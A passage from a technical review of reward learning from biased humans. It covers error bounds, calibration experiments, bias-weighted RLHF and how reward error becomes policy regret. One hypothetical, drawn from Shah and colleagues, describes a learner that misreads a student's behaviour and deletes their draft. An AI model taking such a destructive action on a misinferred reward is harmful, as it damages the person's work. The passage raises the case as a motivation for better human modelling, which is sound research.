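If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08 on average, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. To halve that distance, the designers would have to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from three facts about ℓ(t), the average log-probability of the person's choices under the learner's model with an assumed reward of t.

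1. The estimate θ̂ maximises ℓ. Because ℓ curves downwards at a rate of at least c, its value at the true θ is lower by at least (c/2)|θ̂ − θ|².
2. No model can give the person's choices a higher average log-probability than their real probabilities h do, so ℓ(θ̂) is at most that ceiling.
3. By the definition of the divergence, ℓ(θ) is exactly D below the ceiling.

So (c/2)|θ̂ − θ|² is at most D. This version requires only the learner's model to be log-concave, which its designers can check. Hong and colleagues also require the person's real behaviour to be log-concave. They also claim that their published proof covers finite data, but in it they drop a term that they mistake for a divergence, which could not be negative. The term can be negative, and it is −0.12 for the owner who feels each minute as 1.5.

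For the same owner, the tightness of the bound depends on what the robot already knows about θ. If the robot asks about 2-minute detours, the owner accepts half of them, while the robot's model predicts that a person with θ = 3 would accept 73 per cent. The divergence is 0.12. If the robot already knows that θ lies between 1 and 3, c is 0.197 and the bound allows an error of 1.1 minutes, close to the actual error of 1. If it knows only that θ lies between 0 and 10, c falls to about 0.0003, because a person with θ = 10 would accept almost every 2-minute detour. The bound then allows an error of 27 minutes. The constant γ weakens the bound of Zhu and colleagues for the same reason.

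Human models can also break the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up from the centre is the best choice if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. When a learner sees the person move up, two separate ranges of θ could explain it, and a slight change in the human model can make the learner's estimate jump from one to the other. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

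Their set-up also leaves out the other two parts of the error. They remove ambiguity by assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and they remove sampling error by defining the true reward as the one that best fits the observed choices under the person's real behaviour. After ten answers to well-placed questions, a robot with a perfect human model may still be wrong by more than a minute, yet the theorem would give an error of zero. A complete bound has to add these two parts to the theorem's bound.

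The learner also cannot estimate D from its own data. Once the robot has settled on a θ of 2, its model predicts that the owner will accept 2-minute detours half the time, and the owner does. The fit is perfect because the wrong reward reproduces the effect of the bias. D compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction at the true reward, so measuring it requires calibration tasks where the experimenter already knows that reward.

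### Mistakes that stay small and mistakes that grow

Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion about two common mistakes, a wrong discount factor and a wrong picture of how the world responds to actions. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence for both. If the person discounts at γ′ and the learner assumes γ, then with A actions and rewards of at most R_max,

D ≤ 2A · R_max · |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

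The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as the mistake does, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. But the constants are so large that, in practice, the formula guarantees almost nothing unless the mistake is tiny. Hong and colleagues' gridworlds have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person discounted at 0.97 instead, the formula would allow a divergence of 500. Even with c at 0.5, the learned reward could then be 45 units off, whereas the learner considered only values between 1 and 4.

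A small mistake about a person's discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a prize 100 steps later. If the person's discount factor is 0.97 per step, the prize is worth 0.97⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 21 units. A learner that assumes 0.98 infers about 7.5 units. The error is a factor of 2.8 at 100 steps and about 28,000 at 1,000, because each step multiplies it by 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01.

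A mistake about the consistency β is much less harmful. If β is really 1.5 and the owner has no bias, a robot that assumes β = 1 and keeps asking about its best guess still finds the right θ, because the answers are evenly split at x = θ whatever β is. When every weight in the reward is unknown, a wrong β scales all the learned weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. A wrong β causes trouble only if the scale matters and the questions are off-centre, as when the robot asks only about 3-minute detours.

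### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues looked for large errors in practice by giving simulated demonstrators one bias at a time. In three gridworlds, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a more distant goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance and headed for the goal too boldly, while others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the nearby square. In both cases, the error in the learned reward was small when the divergence was small. The researchers computed these errors exactly instead of estimating them from sampled demonstrations.

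The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others were still learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. They improved the learner's model of the human in stages, starting with a near-perfect player and ending with the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

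This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas psychologists refining a theory may correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out. The learner also had to infer only one unknown number in each experiment. With many unknowns, some direction of the reward is more likely to have low curvature, and the bound is weak in such directions.

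People who are still learning a task present a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average regret shrinks to zero with practice. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state, because a beginner's mistakes need not depend on how bad the alternatives are. If the beginner follows a noisy-rational or similar rule, the paper can bound the largest error in the learned reward in terms of how often the person visited each state. It notes that noisy rationality is unrealistic here, since a person would have to know the exact value of every action to choose with those probabilities.

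### When the learner misjudges the situation

Even if the person is unbiased, the learner may misinterpret the answers because it lacks information about what the person was judging. Suppose the robot's camera flags some passes as close, but the owner knows that only 80 per cent of them are. If θ is 3, avoiding a flagged pass is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 minutes to the owner. A robot that treats every flagged pass as close will estimate θ as 2.4.

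Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound this kind of error for comparisons of whole trajectories. The learner never sees the true state. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these beliefs after every observation, using a model of the world that it has itself learned from data. Each update adds a little error. They prove that the average error in the beliefs stays bounded over time if

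α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations. When the overlaps are large, old mistakes fade before new ones accumulate. With κ_P at 0.8 and κ_Φ at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice what a single update adds. With both at 0.5, α is 1.25, so the theorem's condition fails and it gives no guarantee. The condition can also fail in nearly predictable worlds, where an early mistake may persist.

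If the average error in the beliefs is at most ε, the error in the learned reward has a bound of the form

(a term proportional to √(d/n)) + (a term proportional to √ε),

for n comparisons and d features, with ε small. More comparisons shrink only the sampling term. Once n is well above a multiple of 1/ε, nearly all of the bound comes from the learner's model of the world, and further effort is better spent on improving that. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that this is an upper bound, so the real error could be smaller. They also assume that the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and human bias would have to be added on top.

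### Replacing the human model with a limit on mistakes

A learner can avoid modelling the person's errors in detail if it knows how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require a declared limit for each demonstrator, meaning the most that their policy could fall short of the best one under the true reward. With ε_k as the limit for demonstrator k, the learner keeps every reward r that satisfies

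(return of the best policy under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k for all k.

These inequalities are linear in the reward, like Ng and Russell's conditions, and they describe the same region when every limit is zero. They contain no choice probabilities, so the cause of the mistakes does not matter as long as the limits hold.

Without random noise, the owner who feels each minute as 1.5 accepts detours up to 2 minutes and refuses longer ones. If the true θ is 3, the owner's worst mistake is refusing a detour just over 2 minutes long, which loses almost 1 minute. With the loss limited to 1 minute per choice, the robot keeps every θ from 1 to 3. This set includes the true value, at its edge, and more answers from this owner will never shrink it.

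A second flawed demonstrator can shrink the bound. Suppose the owner's partner has the same true θ but feels each minute of delay as only 45 seconds. The partner accepts detours up to 4 minutes and also loses at most 1 minute per choice, so the robot keeps values from 3 to 5. This range overlaps the owner's only at 3, so the robot finds the exact answer although neither person chooses well. This works because the two err in opposite directions and both limits on loss are exact. With looser limits of 1.5 minutes, the overlap runs from 2.5 to 3.5.

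Kim and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, as long as nobody's limit is raised. The set comes close to the rewards that fit a perfect demonstrator if some mixture of the available demonstrators has small limits and nearly matches perfect behaviour. The same holds if, for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose limit is nearly exact and whose behaviour rules that reward out. They also construct cases in which fitting a noisy-rational model, or ranking the demonstrators, leaves an error that does not shrink while the guaranteed error of their own method approaches zero.

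Two experiments tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the first, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the previous one, so the twentieth was perfect. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, different from everyone else's. The table shows how far the truly best policy appears to fall short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, where 0 is ideal.

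| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Noisy-rational model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Noisy-rational model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The noisy-rational model hardly improved when each demonstrator had a different weakness, because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. With all five demonstrators, a learned score based on declared limits preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The noisy-rational model averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

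All these demonstrators were artificial and shared one true reward. With real people, it is hard to know what limits to declare. If the robot's designers set the owner's limit at half a minute, the robot keeps values from 1.5 to 2.5 and excludes the true value without warning. If they make the same mistake about the partner, the two sets no longer overlap, which at least shows that a limit is wrong or that the two people want different things. Where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while the learned reward still performs well in validation. This may work for training a system, but limits chosen this way no longer guarantee that the set contains the true reward. To keep the guarantee, the designers need evidence from calibration tasks about how large people's mistakes are.

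## Human-subject experiments that measure the bias

An experimenter who sets the reward in a calibration task can measure how far people depart from the best behaviour, then apply the measured range to tasks where the reward is unknown.

### Correcting the interval

For the owner who feels each minute of delay as a minute and a half, the calibration task could be a delivery game played for money. The owner loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 6 points for each close pass. The owner sits through each detour once, with no clock in view, and then decides whether the robot should take it to avoid one close pass. A player who judges time correctly accepts detours of up to 6 minutes. If the owner accepts only those of up to 4 minutes, each minute counts as 6/4 = 1.5 minutes in the owner's decisions.

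Because the answers are noisy, the game gives only a range for the distortion k, the number of minutes that one minute feels like. With a consistency β of 1, the log-odds of accepting an x-minute detour are 6 − kx, so an answer near the switching point of 4 minutes adds 0.25 × 4² = 4 to the information about k. After 96 answers, the 95 per cent interval for k runs from 1.4 to 1.6, and the owner will have waited more than six hours. Raising the penalty for a close pass to 12 points would move the switching point to 8 minutes and reduce the number of answers needed to 24. That would halve the waiting time, but it works only if k is the same for long waits as for short ones.

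The robot's 62 answers about real deliveries put the owner's switching point between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes. The true θ is the switching point multiplied by the distortion, so

1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 ≤ θ ≤ 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.0.

The corrected interval contains the true value of 3, which the original interval did not. If each of the two intervals holds with a probability of 95 per cent, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10 per cent, whether or not their errors are independent. Both therefore hold with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For an overall guarantee of 95 per cent, each interval has to hold with a probability of 97.5 per cent, which widens the corrected interval to about 2.0 to 4.1.

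After 10,000 questions about deliveries, the corrected interval runs from 2.7 to 3.3. More questions can't narrow it beyond 2.8 to 3.2 unless the owner also plays more of the game.

Multiplying the endpoints gives a safe interval, but one slightly wider than necessary. The original interval assumes a β of 1, but the owner's answers fit a β of 1.5, so they locate the switching point more precisely than that interval implies. If the robot instead refits its model with the distortion included, and the owner's consistency in felt minutes is known to be 1, the interval narrows to about 2.3 to 3.7.

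### Two weak points

The bias may differ between the game and real deliveries, and a correction measured in the game can then do more harm than no correction. In the game, the owner sits and waits, but during real deliveries the owner may be busy with other work and judge time correctly. The true θ would then be 2, which is in the middle of the uncorrected interval but outside the corrected interval of 2.1 to 4.0.

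The other weak point is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Choices in the game, like choices between real routes, don't show whether the owner misjudges time or simply finds waiting that unpleasant. The experimenter can test this by asking how long each wait lasted. Suppose the owner says 6 minutes after a wait of 4. The owner is factually mistaken, but the robot shouldn't necessarily correct for the mistake. If the owner wants to avoid the experience of waiting, and the wait feels like 6 minutes, then felt time is the right measure and the true θ is 2. Treating felt time as an error is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and no timing test can replace it.

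### People with a known reward

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, comes closest to a calibration task with real participants. Participants learned a delivery game on a grid. In one example, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred. The researchers knew the reward behind these answers because they had taught everyone the points.

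The researchers wanted to know how people turn a known reward into a choice. Most learning methods assume that people compare partial return, the points earned within each clip. People may instead compare the regret of each clip, which is the total by which its moves fall short of the best moves available:

sum over steps t of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

where V*(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. Suppose one vehicle collects a coin while driving away from the goal, and another approaches the goal without reaching it. The first clip has the higher partial return and the second has the lower regret. A person who chooses the second clip is being sensible, but a learner that assumes partial return would take the choice as evidence that coins are bad.

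Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model without changing the reward. In the first experiment, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, which is impossible in practice because it requires the reward to be known already. In other experiments, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities or just changed the wording of the question. One version of the game also had tunnels with random exits, where regret differs from the change in expected return. That change is the points earned in a clip plus the improvement in the vehicle's prospects, including any improvement due to luck.

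| Intervention | Target model | Participants (treated / control) | Answers moved towards the model | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Quantities on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
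| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

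The rows for the new game show whether the training carried over. After training in the delivery game, participants compared clips from a game with a spaceship and different points. People trained in partial return kept using it, while people trained in regret answered much like the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and those participants reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group's answers already fitted regret fairly well. These results are only indirect evidence about whether the biases people bring with them would carry over, because the experiment tested a rule they had just been taught.

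The wording of a question also affected the answers. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards partial return. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to use the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. A bias measured with one wording may therefore differ in size with another.

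The researchers scored each group by how improbable its answers were, on average, under the target model with the known reward. That score is the sum of the randomness of the answers and the divergence D that the bound of Hong and colleagues requires, so a lower score may mean that people followed the model more closely or only that they answered more consistently. The significance tests treat every comparison as independent, although each person supplied up to 50 of them, so the p-values are probably too small. In the smaller experiments, the researchers replaced participants who had not understood the game or had not paid attention. The analysis also leaves out answers of "can't tell", so the study provides little evidence about how people answer questions they can't decide, which are the ones an efficient learner asks most.

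### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

A designer may guess the wrong type of bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a learner that explains the behaviour as impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

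Their alternative is to learn the person's planner from calibration tasks. It has two steps.

1. In tasks with known rewards, the learner trains a neural network to predict what the person does, given the task and the reward.
2. In tasks with unknown rewards, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's predictions match the person's behaviour.

This requires the person to plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption is reasonable for variations of one task, but people probably have different biases in different kinds of task because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each.

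The demonstrators were all simulated and moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. Two preferred immediate rewards too strongly, and one of these didn't anticipate that preference. Another looked only a few steps ahead. The last two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve. The learner saw 7,000 tasks with known rewards and had to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The table shows how much of the best possible true reward a perfect planner obtained using the inferred rewards, averaged separately over the six noise-free and six noisy demonstrators.

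| Human model | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal (neural network) | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed noisily rational (neural network) | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed near-optimal (exact calculation) | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. They compare the two for an optimal demonstrator, where the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planner 87. The exact calculation also does better with noiseless demonstrators that are biased, but it does far worse with most of the noisy ones. The results are more favourable to calibration when averaged over all twelve demonstrators, with the planner learned from known rewards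 scoring highest, at 89.5 per cent.

The learner could learn without known rewards only if it started from a network trained on an optimal planner. Without that start it scored about 3 per cent, because it could mistake a person who seeks R for one who avoids −R. Calibration tasks rule out that mistake, but 7,000 of them, each with a complete policy, are far too many to ask of a human participant. For real people, the model of the bias has to be much simpler than a neural network, perhaps a single number like the distortion k.

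### How exact the model of the bias has to be

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, examined how much it matters that a simple model will never describe a person exactly. They also used simulated people, because an experimenter can't assign a real person one bias at a time and nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check an estimate against it. Asking people for their rewards would not solve the second problem, since the experimenter would have to make assumptions about the biases in their answers. A calibration task avoids this problem by setting the reward, but then it tests people on the experimenter's reward rather than their own.

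The simulated people calculated the value of their actions in the usual way, except for one change to the calculation. For example, some exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, some gave extra weight to losses, and some ignored everything more than a few steps ahead. The researchers placed them in small random environments and computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards from their behaviour.

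When the learner assumed noisy rationality instead of the true bias, its posterior could be worse than the prior, so it would have done better not to observe the person. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner with the right type but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and the same was true of a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it. This is encouraging for calibration, because a range such as 1.4 to 1.6 gives the type and an approximate strength.

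Surprisingly, when the learner knew the bias exactly, biased people often revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational ones. Every type of bias except the extra weight on losses had this effect at one or more strengths. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the learner needed 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four rewards and revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged normally if it did not, which revealed about 1 bit.

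These figures are the same kind of information gain used to choose questions, but calculated for behaviour instead of answers. Chan and colleagues prove that there are environments of any size where rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational behaviour identifies it completely.

The delivery robot can benefit in the same way if its owner never makes random mistakes. Suppose θ is either 3 or 6 and the only street has a 2.5-minute detour. An unbiased owner accepts the detour in both cases. To an owner with the distortion, it feels like 3.75 minutes, so that owner refuses if θ is 3 and accepts if θ is 6. But this advantage depends on the robot being unable to choose the question. A robot that can ask about a 4.5-minute detour gets the same information from the unbiased owner, without needing to know anyone's distortion.

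Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, to reveal more about their reward function. They did not test this. The fatigue in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggests that such training would have to be easy to follow.

### Decisions under uncertainty

A learner that cannot choose its questions may get the same benefit from uncertainty in the world. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers someone who must make a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is right, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability q of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows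 q for each patient can therefore find c from the probability at which the doctor's decisions change. If the diagnosis is always certain, every doctor makes the same decisions and c remains unknown, however many cases the observer sees.

The number of cases needed follows from a short argument. Suppose that a patient's q falls within ε above c with a probability of at least pε, and within ε below c with at least the same probability. The estimate can be wrong by more than ε only if none of the m patients falls in one of these two ranges. For each range, the chance of that is at most (1 − pε)^m, which is less than e^(−pεm). Adding the two chances and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

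m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε).

A hypothetical street has a fixed 3-minute detour, and its direct route leads to a close pass with probability q, which the owner knows. An owner with a θ of 6 takes the detour whenever 6q is at least 3, so they switch to it at q = 0.5. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across decisions, 74 decisions locate the switch to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, which puts θ between about 5.5 and 6.7. If the close pass were certain, the owner's choices would show only that θ is at least 3.

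The method also tolerates some kinds of bias, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decisions possible with those. If the observer knows which facts the doctor uses, the same formula holds, with q replaced by a similar quantity based on those facts alone. If the observer has to infer them, the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε and requires a further technical condition. Laidlaw and Russell also show that knowing only that the doctor's expected cost is close to the lowest possible leaves c uncertain, even with unlimited data. The declared limits of Kim and colleagues leave a range of possible rewards for the same reason.

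These results are theorems and involved no participants. Laidlaw and Russell prefer observed decisions to questions partly because people may judge an option differently when reading about it than when experiencing it. But their method assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, and they acknowledge that real people may not. If the owner treats a 40 per cent chance as 50 per cent, the owner's decisions change at 0.4 and the robot infers a θ of 7.5. The experimenter would first have to measure that bias too, for instance in a game with known points and odds.

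### Giving biased answers less weight

Large collections of comparisons for language models come from many annotators, and running a calibration task with each of them would be expensive. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model judge each answer instead. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. The judge estimates the probability b that the chosen answer reflects such a bias, and the learner then uses

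β = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − b)))

as the consistency for that answer. The threshold t and the steepness s are fixed in advance. Answers that look biased get a β near 0 and have little effect on the learned reward. The judge assesses the answer and not just the question, so someone who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps their full weight.

Horter and colleagues simulated the bias in their experiments. They took multiple-choice questions from two collections designed to provoke cognitive biases and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model trained on the larger collection with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2 per cent of the time. With the adjusted β it was correct 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. On the smaller collection, the model was correct about 10 per cent of the time with the fixed β and 49.2 per cent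 with the adjusted β, but the test had only 21 questions and the gain over the untrained model was not significant.

The improvement over a fixed β depends on how accurately the judge recognises each type of bias. It was over 80 percentage points for all 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge's accuracy was below 55 per cent. For some types the judge was systematically wrong, and Horter and colleagues reversed its verdicts using 20 labelled examples per type. They also chose s and t using questions with known answers. The method therefore still needs calibration data, though more for the judge than for the annotators.

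Weighting can correct a bias only if some annotators don't share it. Suppose a pair of answers gets three biased labels for every correct one. The learned reward then favours the correct answer only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. Weighting can't correct the bias of the owner with the distorted sense of time, because it affects all 62 of the owner's answers equally. Halving β for all of them would widen the robot's interval to between 1 and 3, but the estimate would stay at 2.

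Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide that a person did not mean what they said. They reply that they reinterpret answers only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. This reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer, but less convincing for biases such as a strong dislike of losses, because the person may simply dislike losses that much.

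### Cross-checks between kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback may have different biases, which gives a learner another way to detect them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind has its own human model. In the model for stops, for example, the chance that the person intervenes grows with the accumulated cost of the mistakes so far, and recent mistakes count for more. The learner multiplies the probabilities:

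posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R).

Baur and colleagues approximate this posterior with neural networks. In tests with simulated feedback, combining several kinds of feedback gave better results than using any one kind, and produced policies that were more robust to changes in the environment. Because the people were simulated, the tests could not reveal unexpected biases.

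When people are biased, multiplying the probabilities can hide a conflict between kinds of feedback. Suppose the owner's true θ is 4, but they overstate their patience by 2 minutes when the robot asks. Their answers to 62 questions might give an interval of 5.5 to 6.5, while 62 choices that the robot silently observed give 3.5 to 4.5. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one of the human models is probably wrong. A learner that multiplies the probabilities without checking reports 4.6 to 5.4, which excludes both the true value and the value the owner stated. The learner should compare the separate estimates before combining them. Baur and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty in their posterior to examine how consistent the kinds of feedback are.

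A conflict between two kinds of feedback does not show which one is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, because a distorted sense of time would shift both spoken answers and silent choices. The cross-check works best when their sources of error are as different as possible.

Ratings could provide one such source. Comparing two bad routes cannot reveal that both are bad, but rating them can. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) learn a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They pick one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted return and adjust the reward until the ranks match the ratings. They prove that the method keeps exactly the rewards that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. The true reward is among them if the learner can represent it and every rating is correct.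 One wrong rating may exclude it, as in the binary search of Amin and colleagues.

Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from real people for two simulated robot tasks. Their method beat an earlier one that learns from ratings, although participants varied a good deal. Participants reported that giving ratings took little mental effort. This comparison of two learning methods does not show how large the raters' bias was.

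### Errors that nobody has measured

None of these studies has measured a bias in real people and then used the result to correct an error bound in a new task. The UK AI Security Institute lists related gaps in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. The institute asks which ways of collecting judgements would reduce systematic error when people judge the work of an AI system that knows more than they do.

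One suggestion is to give more weight to answers people are confident in. This should reduce noise if confident people are more often right, but it may not help with bias, since someone who misjudges time can still be sure of their answer. Another is to pool several people's answers, which averages out their separate mistakes but leaves any shared ones. The agenda also includes the question of whether raters should discuss their answers first, which could correct a shared mistake or spread one person's mistake to the whole group.

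Giving people more time to reflect may reduce the bias, but they then answer fewer questions. If the owner takes twice as long over each question, the robot gets 31 answers instead of 62, and its margin of error grows from 0.5 to 0.7 minutes. The extra time is worthwhile only if it reduces the bias by more than 0.2 minutes, and finding out whether it does requires a calibration task.

AISI also asks how people use help from an AI system when they rate answers. Raters may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. An experimenter could measure both errors by giving raters some questions with known answers and varying the accuracy of the advice.

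The hardest tasks may have no known answers to check raters against. The agenda assumes that someone could in theory determine an output's quality, such as whether a program does what it should, even if the raters can't. If that is too slow or too expensive, experimenters have to measure people's errors on easier problems and assume that the errors are no larger on the hard ones.

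## How an error in the reward becomes a loss in behaviour

An interval for θ bounds the error in the learned reward, but the owner cares about the regret of the policy that the robot derives from that reward. A short argument turns a bound on the error into a bound on the regret. It requires the error to be small for every action in every state, whereas most reward-learning methods control only the average error.

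### A small error everywhere

Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every action in every state. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the true reward and Ĵ(π) its return under the learned reward. The two rewards can differ by ε at the first step, which counts in full, by ε at the second, which counts γ times as much, and so on. For every policy, therefore,

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

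Now let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the learned reward. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Each of the other two is at most ε/(1 − γ), so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. The regret can reach this bound of 2. Suppose an agent must settle in one of two rooms with true rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 per step, and the learned reward is 0.51 for both. The agent may pick the worse room and lose 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 2 with discounting.

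The delivery robot does a little better because the penalty for each minute is known exactly. If its estimate is within half a minute of θ, it chooses wrongly only when the detour's length lies between the estimate and θ, and it then loses at most half a minute for one close pass. On a route with twenty close passes, the same error in θ could lead to a loss of 10 minutes. With several unknown weights, the confidence ellipsoid must be narrow in every direction that could affect the choice between policies.

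### A small error on average

Researchers usually report a reward model's average error over a set of test cases. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, all equally common in the test data, and the learned reward is exact for 999 of them. For the last pair, the learned reward is 1 when the true reward is 0, so the average error is 0.001. If no single error exceeded 0.001, regret would be at most 0.2.

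But a policy may be able to reach the faulty case and stay there. Its learned return is then 100 and its true return is close to zero. If the best policy that avoids the faulty case earns 0.9 per step, optimising the learned reward leads to the faulty case and loses about 90 in true return.

An average error limits regret only if the policy does not visit any case much more often than it appears in the test data. Suppose neither π* nor π̂ visits any case more than κ times as often as it appears there. The average error along their paths is then at most κε, and by the earlier argument regret is at most 2κε/(1 − γ). In the example κ is 1,000, so the limit is 200, which is more than the policy could lose.

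*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related bound for policies that keep some randomness. Their regret is at most a constant times the average error in the estimated value of each action. The constant grows with the square root of κ and the length of the task, and it also grows as the policy becomes less random. A small average error in values is harder to achieve than a small average error in rewards, because one overrated case raises the estimated value of every state from which the agent can reach it.

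### The theorems of Fluri, Lang and colleagues

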